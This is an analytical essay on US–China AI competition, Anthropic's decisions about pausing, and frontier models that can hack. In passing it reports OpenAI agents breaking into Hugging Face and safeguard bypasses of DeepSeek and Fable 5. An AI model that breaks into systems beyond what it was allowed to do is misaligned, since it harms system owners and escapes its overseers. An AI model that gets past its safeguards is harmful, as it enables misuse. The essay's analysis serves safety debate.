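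Anthropic also objects to the word "race", because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. It expects a continuing contest over the best models, their use at home, their sale abroad, and political stability during the economic change. That weakens the case for taking extreme risks to be first, since a country that falls behind in a continuing contest can catch up. Yet the paper also calls the present a potentially "once-in-a-generation opportunity" to secure the lead, which seems to imply a finish line. Anthropic would need to show that a lead won by 2028 would last, and it relies mainly on the idea that AI will speed up AI research, which may happen but is the disputed part of the argument.

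### Does American progress help China keep up?

Anthropic thinks that Chinese companies have talented researchers but stay close to the frontier by getting around American restrictions. It describes two main methods.

Smugglers bring some American chips into China, and American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth 2.5 billion dollars. Chinese companies can also use American chips by training models in foreign data centres. Anthropic cites a report that Alibaba and ByteDance were doing this in South-East Asia. Export law did not prevent it because the law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. The November 2026 rule aims to close this gap.

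The other is distillation, in which Chinese developers use thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect an American model's answers. This gives them much of the model's ability without paying for all the research behind it. Anthropic also says that Chinese developers use American models to speed up their own research.

If Anthropic is right about distillation, Chinese developers can copy American progress after a delay. Suppose, using invented numbers, that American models start 6 points ahead of Chinese ones on some scale of ability and improve by 1 point a month. Chinese developers can improve by half a point a month on their own, or they can match whatever American models could do six months earlier. The table shows where both would stand after two years, and what would happen if American developers worked at half speed or blocked copying.

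| American policy | American models | Chinese models | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed, copying continues | 30 | 24 | 6 months |
| Half speed, copying continues | 18 | 15 | 6 months |
| Full speed, copying blocked | 30 | 12 | 18 months |
| Half speed, copying blocked | 18 | 12 | 12 months |

While copying continues, working at full speed makes both countries' models more powerful without lengthening the American lead, which is a poor result for anyone who fears either Chinese AI or loss of control. With these numbers, American developers end up further ahead if they block the copying, even while working more slowly, than if they work at full speed and let it continue.

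American companies still benefit somewhat from having the better model during those six months, especially if they can use it to fix software before attackers get something similar. Copying probably can't reproduce everything the better model can do, and rivals can learn much less from a developer's best model if it is kept private. Chinese researchers also make discoveries, some of which help American companies.

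Still, Anthropic's recommendations mostly aim to protect the lead through stricter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and laws against distillation. It thinks these could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. If so, the paper is a better argument for export controls and security than for building more dangerous models sooner. Anthropic could reply that there would be no lead to protect if American companies stopped. That is a reason for them to stay ahead, but they may be able to do so while moving much more slowly than they could.

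Critics expect the controls to backfire by pushing China to make its own chips. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner 2024) describes a $47.5 billion Chinese semiconductor fund, announced in May 2024, as part of China's retaliation. Anthropic replies that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before the controls began, and that China's chipmakers are still far behind. Anthropic's argument is the stronger one for the next few years, because Huawei produces so few chips, but it is a less reliable guide to the 2030s.

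### Would either side cut safety?

American officials have cited competition as a reason for fewer rules. When Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, Sacks said the order had held back American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". Ryan Hass, introducing Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), says that the administration often uses the race to explain its efforts to limit regulation of AI companies. This is fairly strong evidence that the United States would give up some caution for speed. But officials could make that trade for sales or military power even if they doubted that AGI was near and didn't expect superintelligence.

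Chinese developers do less visible safety work than American ones. Anthropic cites a finding that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025, and none had published tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. In tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

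These results are worrying, but they do not show that Chinese developers neglect safety in order to reach superintelligence first. The developers may have less money for testing, face different demands from customers, or not take the danger seriously. The Chinese government also regulates some aspects of AI quite actively, and it supported the launch of a national AI safety association in February 2025. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke see this as a real opportunity for cooperation. But much of the published material consists of statements of principle, which a government can sincerely mean and still relax under pressure.

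The clearest race to AGI may be among American companies, as Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete directly for customers and researchers, and all three are trying to build very powerful AI. A company that releases a model early because an American rival is about to release one cannot honestly give China as the reason.

### How can belief in a race start one?

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, distinguished the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of talking about one. Werner describes how such talk could cause a race. American companies tell their government that the leader in AI will gain a permanent advantage. Chinese leaders hear this too and conclude they must catch up. Their new spending then seems to confirm the original warning, so Americans speed up again. The missile gap had a similar effect, when the American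 response to nonexistent Soviet missiles gave Moscow a reason to build more.

In a trust game, two states can start racing without any change in the technology or in what either side wants. In the simplified example with two equal states, a state that rated a catastrophe at 5 did best to pause if it thought its rival was more than 38 per cent likely to pause. Suppose Beijing puts that chance at 50 per cent, then hears an American president say that whoever wins AI wins, and lowers its estimate to 30 per cent. Racing is now its better choice. If Washington notices and lowers its own estimate of the chance that Beijing will pause, each government will have good evidence that the other is racing.

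Talk of a race also weakens the people who might prevent one. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out in July 2025. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant had complained that the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is evidence from only one conversation, but the claim is plausible, because an official who proposes slowing down is easy to dismiss if the other side has just announced that it wants global dominance.

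China could also respond to American progress by trying to stop it. Werner fears that if Chinese leaders believed the predictions of a decisive advantage but did not think they could match it, they might attack Taiwan, where many of the world's advanced chips are made. Bauschard similarly argues that the large lead many Americans want could look to China like "a closing window". Americans who are confident that a lead will keep the peace therefore have to explain why China would wait for it to become permanent.

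American rhetoric doesn't deserve all the blame. American fears of losing an AI race grew after China published an ambitious AI plan in 2017. Chinese leaders can also see how much American companies spend and what their models can do, and they would worry about both even if American officials spoke tactfully. Export controls probably alarm them more than any speech. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin reasonably accepts that the competition and its risks are real while doubting that there is a single decisive race for AGI.

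### What would show that a race had begun?

A race between the two states should leave some traces, although most of them have other possible explanations.

| Sign of a race | Situation in December 2026 | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The Chinese state concentrates its best chips in one AGI programme | No public sign of it | A shared computing service for ordinary companies |
| Beijing makes superintelligence a national goal with a deadline | It has promised only to explore paths to AGI | A slogan to attract investment |
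| Leading researchers stop publishing and companies stop releasing models | Chinese companies seem to be keeping more of their best models private | They want to charge for them |
| Washington consistently denies China advanced chips | It approved large sales, then tightened other rules | Pressure for a trade deal |
| Governments waive safety tests to beat a rival's date | American officials cite China against regulation, but without a date | General dislike of regulation |

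Several of these changes together would be much more convincing than any one alone. If China took chips away from Alibaba and Tencent, moved their best researchers into a closed laboratory and stopped publishing its results, commercial motives would not easily explain all three. Rendall and colleagues note that we do not yet see the secrecy and technology controls that accompanied the nuclear arms race.

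The two governments have also continued to talk. In November 2026 Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But at about the same time Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The talks do not rule out a race, since rivals can talk while racing. It would be a bad sign if either side broke off the talks while hiding its research and gathering its chips.

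## Can a developer in the lead make AI safer?

If the clearest race to AGI is among American companies, a company that fears AI can either refuse to take part or try to lead and be more careful than the others. Anthropic chose to compete, and it defends this choice with a version of the arms-race argument in which the rivals include OpenAI as well as China. The argument is that someone will lead, and that it is better for the leader to be careful because its conduct matters.

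### The case for a careful leader

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in 2024 that democracies need a large enough lead over China to have time for safety work. He expected the greatest danger to come when AI systems take over AI research, because they might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months. Developers might then need to stop for six months to check that a new system was safe, or move much of their computing power from capabilities to alignment. He thought democracies could do this with a two-year lead but would almost certainly rush on if their lead were only two months. He doubted that a treaty could hold while the race was close, since either side could gain so much by breaking it, so he wanted the democracies to get well ahead first and then offer China a deal.

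The model by Armstrong and colleagues gives some support to the idea that a developer in the lead can make AI safer, because the leading team in the model takes more care as its lead grows. But that team has no other use for its spare time, while a real company can use a lead to earn money or get even further ahead.

Anthropic's "race to the top" relies more on setting an example. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. He says recruitment is one way good practices spread. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

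A developer in the lead can make AI safer only if it is more careful than whoever would lead in its place. Its lead must also be long enough to make a difference, and it must use that lead for safety when the time comes. Finally, its presence must not make other developers hurry so much that the benefit disappears.

When StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, posted news of Anthropic's latest delay, a reader called RogerDearnaley replied with some rough numbers. Suppose AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly, and only 60 per cent if another company does. He concluded that stopping alone would then be a bad bet. If we add the assumption that Anthropic has a one in four chance of finishing first, the chances of a good outcome are:

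- Anthropic competes: (0.25 × 0.8) + (0.75 × 0.6) = 0.65
- Anthropic stops: 0.6

Competing raises the chance of a good outcome by five percentage points. But if Anthropic's presence makes every company hurry, and the hurry lowers that chance by more than five points whoever wins, the world is better off without Anthropic in the race. The company's extra care helps only if it wins, unless other companies follow its example. If they copy enough of its methods to raise their own chance of a good outcome from 60 to 65 per cent, competing adds almost nine points, before subtracting the effect of haste.

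### Do other companies follow?

Other companies have copied some of Anthropic's practices. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on the most severe risks, notes in a footnote that the company's new reports on models' capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that company frameworks of this kind also became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Those laws bind companies that might never have followed anyone's example. This is fairly good evidence for Amodei's theory, though companies have mostly copied testing and reporting, which need not slow a company down much.

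Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has more influence if it leads, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws its competitors into two races, one to better standards and one to superintelligence. He considers Anthropic's own standards far too low for superintelligence, so he thinks this is a bad trade. He also points to Amodei's admission that the race to the top works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. If so, Anthropic could get part of the benefit from second place while accelerating the field less.

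The two men disagree mostly about how much care is enough. Amodei thinks that developers can make the risks "very small" if they make the right choices. Someone who believes this has good reason to want the most careful company in the lead. But if nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence, the most careful company might be almost as likely to fail as the others.

Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing even when doing so hurts it, but says that at other times it doesn't.

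### How much of a lead does caution cost?

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimated the cost of safety rules like California's SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety policies and report serious incidents. Two non-profit organisations already tested models for catastrophic abilities, on budgets he put at $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a company to repeat their work, which is at most a thousandth of the perhaps $25 billion to $75 billion needed to train OpenAI's next big model. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would make the real figure about ten times higher, or 1 per cent of the training cost.

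Alexander expected the next round of demands, such as outside audits, to add perhaps another 1 per cent. He put America's advantage over China in computing power at ten to one, so the new rules would reduce it to about 9.8 to one. He also thought that a tenfold advantage was worth one to two years. If each further tenfold increase is worth the same amount of time, we can convert extra costs into lost time:

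| Extra cost of training | Remaining advantage | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8 to 1 | 3–6 days |
| 10% | 9.1 to 1 | 2–4 weeks |
| 100% | 5 to 1 | 4–7 months |

Alexander based his figure on a few budgets and conversations, but the conclusion would change little if the true figure were five times higher. By contrast, he cited a projection that selling advanced chips to China could cut the American advantage to about two to one. A government that approves such sales has little basis for objecting that a few days of testing would lose the race. Some precautions might even lengthen the lead, since security that prevents an AI from escaping also helps keep out spies.

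So a company can afford the cheaper forms of caution whether or not it leads. This counts against companies that cite China as a reason to skip tests, but it also weakens the case for a careful leader, because a careful company in third place could pay the 1 per cent too. A lead matters when a developer finds something alarming in a test and has to stop while it works out what to do. Alexander's estimate covers the tests but not months of waiting. In the same essay, he accepted that much stricter rules might one day slow American AI enough to matter, especially once China solves its chip shortage.

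### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Companies have written down what they would do in a close race, and their promises have become more conditional. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that a race to AGI would leave no time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It gave the example of a project with a better than even chance of success within two years.

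This promise is unusual because it treats a careful rival as a reason to stop. If every company kept such a promise, the careful ones would join forces instead of hurrying each other. But OpenAI would have to judge that a competitor was both careful enough and about to win. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI comparable to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" was likely if existing trends continued for another year or two. That is close to OpenAI's example, yet OpenAI and Anthropic went on competing. If each believes that it is the careful one, neither has reason to assist the other. In Tan's model of the race, the same belief gives both a reason to go faster.

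OpenAI's 2025 framework does contain a strict rule for its own models. If one reaches a "Critical" capability, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. One such capability is improving AI at five times the 2024 pace for several months. But OpenAI also left itself some room in case a competitor releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It set four conditions for doing so. OpenAI would:

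- confirm rigorously that the risks had really changed;
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
- assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism, but the idea behind it is reasonable. If anyone can already get help with a biological weapon from a competitor's unguarded model, OpenAI protects fewer people by refusing the same help. The idea works much less well for loss of control, since a second poorly controlled system is another chance for something to go wrong. If each system has an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, adding the second raises the chance of at least one disaster from 5 per cent to almost 10 per cent (1 − 0.95² = 0.0975).

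If the last condition means that OpenAI must stay safer than the competitor, it limits how far standards can fall. Two companies that both followed it could not drive each other's standards down, because each would have to stay safer than the other. But a single careless third company could still lead both to lower their standards to slightly above its own. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether it had met the conditions.

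Anthropic made a firmer promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, when it committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped this promise in February 2026. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

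The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* attributes the change to "a collective action problem". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while the rest carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of what other developers do from a more ambitious list of measures for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following [...] unilaterally". It also commits to staying in line with the list when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

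Anthropic's policy is much like that of a player in a trust game who holds back if the others do. It also openly states its limits, and a company that expected to break a promise would mislead people by keeping it in its policy. In return, Anthropic now has to publish reports on the risks of its models, and it aims to have independent outsiders review them. It also publishes safety goals and grades its own progress, though it calls these goals "not hard commitments".

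Even so, the old promise was valuable mainly because it would have applied when pausing would have hurt the company. Anthropic gave it up because it fears a future in which a careful company pauses alone and careless ones take over, a situation it accepts "has not yet arisen". The change also makes it harder to argue that a careful leader will raise everyone's standards, since the leader's own standards now depend partly on what the others do.

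In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that each company faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down together.

### Why Amodei decided to slow down

In June 2026 Amodei wanted the government to test frontier models and block dangerous ones, much as it regulates aircraft. He thought stronger measures might become necessary, perhaps soon, but wrote, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves". Three months later he wanted developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities.

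Amodei gave two reasons in September. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. He feared that progress would outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, which alarmed him. He thought that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults might be able to take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He saw the problem as extending beyond OpenAI, since Anthropic and other companies had had similar but less severe incidents.

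Amodei still thinks it made little sense to call for a slowdown in 2023, because developers would not have known how to use the time. The models of that period had little ability to deceive people or act on their own. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show many of the faults that researchers need to understand, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

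This argument for saving a lead until it is most useful is sensible, and Aschenbrenner's plan depends on the same judgement. But the best time to slow down is also when competitors have most to gain by carrying on, and a company could keep finding reasons to save its lead for later. Amodei's statement that the time had come was therefore important, but people could reasonably wait to see what Anthropic would give up.

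### What Anthropic did

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of data. StanislavKrym quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no specific incident or concern prompted the decision.

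Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures can keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause can reduce misuse and may cost the company sales, but Anthropic's researchers can still use an unreleased model to help build the next one. To address this, Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making AI more capable.

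Amodei would like the law to require a much longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, complains that Anthropic will not wait that long on its own. He had earlier compared the company to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who proposes to slow to 50 when he ought to stop. After seeing the 14-day figure, Häggström decided he should have written 85 instead of 50. Even if developers made no progress during each wait and needed six more generations of models to reach the point of no return, the waits would add up to only 84 days.

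Some readers doubted that the training delay was a sacrifice. Archimedes asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend those weeks on later stages of training anyway. An outsider can't easily rule this out. Another reader thought an employee would expose a fake pause after such a public announcement, and outside evaluators working inside the company could check. RogerDearnaley pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which is harder to explain as part of its normal schedule.

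### How much time does this buy?

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is three months ahead of its nearest competitor, six weeks is nearly half its lead. Six weeks is a smaller share of the American lead over China, which he says is rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group for which Lifland writes, reached a very different figure by estimating when dangerous capabilities would arrive. In its model, the training delay postpones them by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic has not stopped its research. Its staff can still test ideas and write code with the models they already have, then use better methods when pretraining begins.

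The 14-day wait could have a larger effect if Anthropic kept to it the whole time AI was taking over AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate how much waiting would delay superintelligence. The table combines their results with Lifland's.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
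|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | – |

These figures are very uncertain, and the two estimates can't confirm each other because they come from one model. But the explanation is plausible, because researchers can use the previous model during each wait, and it is only slightly worse. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, and 37 days is about a tenth of a year. Even the 60-day wait he wants for everyone would fall well short.

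Anthropic can fairly reply that it delayed pretraining to improve security and alignment, so the number of days is a poor measure of the benefit. If six weeks of work prevented the theft of a model's weights, it might protect far more of the American lead than was lost to the delay. Nobody outside the company can yet tell how much safer the next model will be. The small estimate also weakens any claim that Anthropic has taken a great risk by slowing down, because a delay that barely postpones dangerous capabilities probably reduces the lead in reaching them only slightly.

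Lifland's deeper disagreement with Amodei is about how much time safety needs. His group thinks it would take many years of slower development to make the risk very small, and America is nowhere near that far ahead of China. On this view, neither a careful company nor a careful country could make the risk that small by using its lead to slow down. If Amodei is right that a year or two would achieve most of the reduction in risk, the American lead might be nearly long enough, but only if the American companies slowed down together. A company that slowed down alone would soon fall behind another American company.

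### Should a careful company stop anyway?

Häggström thinks that anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever competitors do. He supports a proposal called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA), which Alexander has argued against and Mowshowitz has defended.

If other companies would reach superintelligence at about the same time, Anthropic would delay very little by stopping, and its safety researchers would lose access to the best models. RogerDearnaley's numbers also support continuing, provided that Anthropic is safer than the others and does not speed them up. But SURA is also meant to change what other people do. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, and if it gave up frontier development soon afterwards, governments would find it hard to dismiss its warnings as marketing. It could do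 this only once, however, and if nobody followed, it would then have little influence over how the others built AI.

Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. That condition is hard to meet, because a company could think a disaster quite likely and still believe that safety was possible. Even if the condition were met, the argument for staying in the race would still apply, since less careful companies might carry on. The promise doesn't mean much unless Anthropic would be willing to stop anyway.

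Competition with China is a weak reason for Anthropic not to pause alone, because OpenAI and Google would still be ahead of the Chinese companies. To justify continuing, Anthropic needs to be clearly more careful than OpenAI and Google. Written policies do not settle whether it is. In April 2025, OpenAI had an explicit rule to halt at a dangerous level of capability, though it might relax its requirements if a competitor did not match them. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its own promise to pause.

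## Does the argument justify building AI hacking tools for security testing?

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both had AI models that could break into computer networks, and both gave selected defenders early access so that the defenders could prepare before criminals and hostile states had anything similar. Their reasoning is a version of the arms-race argument. It is stronger than most versions because a tool that finds a flaw in software can help to remove it, whereas an American atomic bomb could not have stopped a German one from exploding.

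### How attack tools help defenders

An offensive security tool is software that attacks computer systems to test their defences, but real attackers can use it too. A bank, for example, hires testers to break into its network. They report the flaw that let them in, and the software's maker writes a fix, called a patch. Once the bank has installed the patch, nobody can use that flaw to break into its network, including a criminal who discovers it a year later.

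The benefit depends on finishing all of these steps. If testers find a flaw and nobody repairs it, the system is no safer, and more people now know how to get in. Even a patch puts users who are slow to install it at some risk, because attackers can work out which flaw it fixed.

People who say that defenders need hacking tools because attackers will have them may be defending a decision to build a tool, use it privately, share it with chosen defenders, or publish it. Each decision needs its own justification. If attackers will have a tool next year, that is a good reason to let defenders use it now, but a poor reason to publish it now, since most attackers do not have it yet.

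Keeping a tool private does not make it safe either. The US National Security Agency built EternalBlue, a tool that exploited a flaw in Windows, and kept the flaw secret for years. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, and a month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the stolen tool. Many organisations had still not installed the patch in May, when criminals used EternalBlue in the WannaCry attack, which hit more than 200,000 computers and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments.

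### The dispute over Metasploit and Cobalt Strike

Security experts were arguing about published attack tools long before AI could write them. H. D. Moore released Metasploit in 2003 as a free collection of exploits, which are programs that take advantage of known flaws. In 2012, Raphael Mudge released Cobalt Strike, a commercial product that lets testers imitate an intruder already inside a network. Its owners vetted customers, but criminals used stolen and pirated copies.

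In 2020, Recorded Future, a security company, counted more than 10,000 servers that attackers appeared to be using to control other people's computers. About a quarter of them ran two tools written for defenders, Cobalt Strike (13.5 per cent) and Metasploit (10.5 per cent). Some of these servers may have belonged to legitimate testers, and famous tools are easier to detect than private ones, so the true criminal share could be lower, but criminals were still using both tools a great deal.

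Supporters of the tools replied that without them criminals would have used something else, probably harder to recognise. They also said that many companies ignore a flaw until somebody shows what an attacker could do with it. In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe places Metasploit in a series of disputes going back to the 1990s, when the American government tried to restrict strong encryption. He writes that people raised the same fear in every dispute, and that the view that such tools help defenders always won "because it was the correct one".

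The tools' supporters won the policy argument, but that does not show that they were right about the effects. Nobody knows how many attacks would have happened without Cobalt Strike. Skilled criminals could probably have replaced it, while less skilled ones might never have managed the months of work it saved them. Later restrictions were imperfect but still did some good. Microsoft and Fortra, which now owns Cobalt Strike, got a court order in 2023 to take down servers running illegal copies, and Fortra reported two years later that it was seeing 80 per cent fewer of those copies.

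### What Mythos Preview could do

In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it said could surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested the model independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called it "a step up" from earlier models. AISI uses simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges, in which a model has to carry out a whole attack without human help. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and completed another attack, which no model had finished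 before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Nobody was defending the simulated networks, so these results are weak evidence of how the models would perform against a well-guarded company.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding a flaw from writing an exploit for it, two abilities that Anthropic had announced together. The research group combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit-writing, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (with an uncertainty range of 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

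The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million worth of use of the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if as much had been spent on them. Epoch AI cites a start-up's claim that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, and curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than earlier tools.

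The security expert Bruce Schneier went further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calling it simply untrue that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch AI's position seems fairer, because Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms, which saves time for the people who check each report. The uncertainty still matters a good deal for the arms-race argument, because defenders mainly need to find flaws, whereas attackers also need exploits. If the large advance was in writing exploits, the new model added more to attackers' abilities than to what defenders could already do with existing models. Exploits do help defenders somewhat, by proving that a flaw is real and showing which flaws to repair first.

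### Choosing the defenders

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public because, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. Instead, it gave the model to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so they could search their own software for vulnerabilities. In June it added about 150 more from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care.

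Sharing the tools only with chosen defenders raises the problem of who chooses them. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* points out that schools, hospitals and local utilities often cannot afford good defences, and many depend on old systems for which no patches exist. They may have to move to services run by a few large companies with early access. European governments wondered why a private American company was making decisions that affected their national security. At least one group also got around the restriction by accessing Mythos through one of Anthropic's suppliers.

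This kind of American restraint does little to reassure rival states. Just Security expects China and Russia to fear that the United States will use such models against them while their own companies wait for access, which gives Chinese developers another reason to hurry. Glasswing can therefore protect software used worldwide and still worsen the security dilemma.

### The June ban and the release of Fable 5

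On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a successor, Mythos 5 for trusted partners and Claude Fable 5 for everyone. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Fable 5 sent questions about hacking to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Three days after the release, the American government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either version. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both off for everyone.

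The reasons for the order are disputed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several flaws and demonstrate how to exploit one. Anthropic says that much weaker models could do the same. Another explanation, which TechSpot describes as unconfirmed, is that the head of the NSA had told senators that Mythos broke into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. If that happened in an authorised test, it was alarming, but it also exposed the kind of weakness such tests are meant to find.

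Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the ban. Its organiser, Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, told Axios that the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research". Edgard Capdevielle, head of the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that defenders must assume their adversaries already have frontier models, or earlier ones "that are almost as powerful".

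Capdevielle's point also weakens his own case, because if the earlier models are almost as powerful as Fable 5, defenders can use them too and lose little without it. Stamos's complaint was stronger, because a sudden order that a company could obey only by cutting off its own defenders is a bad way to control a tool. Saxe added that AI had not yet brought a surge in successful attacks. That was a fair observation in June, but weak evidence about what would follow a full release, since Anthropic had kept the most capable model from the public.

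The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refused more harmless programming requests. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably innocent, so that a user who slips past the filter is likely to get only low-risk help. It accepts that probably no model can ever be fully protected against such tricks. Releasing Fable 5 therefore counts only partly as publication. Everyone can use the model, but Anthropic tries to stop them from using it as a hacking tool. It can also tighten the filter or withdraw access, which nobody can do once a developer has published a model's weights.

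### Did rivals catch up?

The case for Glasswing depends on a forecast of how soon other developers will match Mythos. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) predicted that many of them would have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. If rivals had been five years away, Anthropic would have had much less reason to give such a tool to 200 organisations.

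The first checks suggested that open-weight models were behind but gaining. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, found that the best open-weight models performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Also in July, CAISI (2026), the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, worked with AISI to test Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found it still well below the leading American models.

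Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was not. Moonshot published the model's weights in November, and on 8 December AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that it matched Mythos 5 on three new and better-protected ranges. The table shows the main results. The individual December scores are from Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026).

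| Test | American result | Chinese open-weight result |
|---|---|---|
| July: average progress through a 32-step attack | Step 28.5 (leading models) | Step 17 (Kimi K3) |
| July: exploits of the most serious kind, out of 41 | 20 (leading models) | 0 (Kimi K3) |
| December: complete attacks on a small company network | 2 of 10 (Mythos 5) | 3 of 10 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
| December: a harder version of that network | No success (Mythos 5) | 1 success (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
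| December: the hardest network | No success (Mythos 5) | No success (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |

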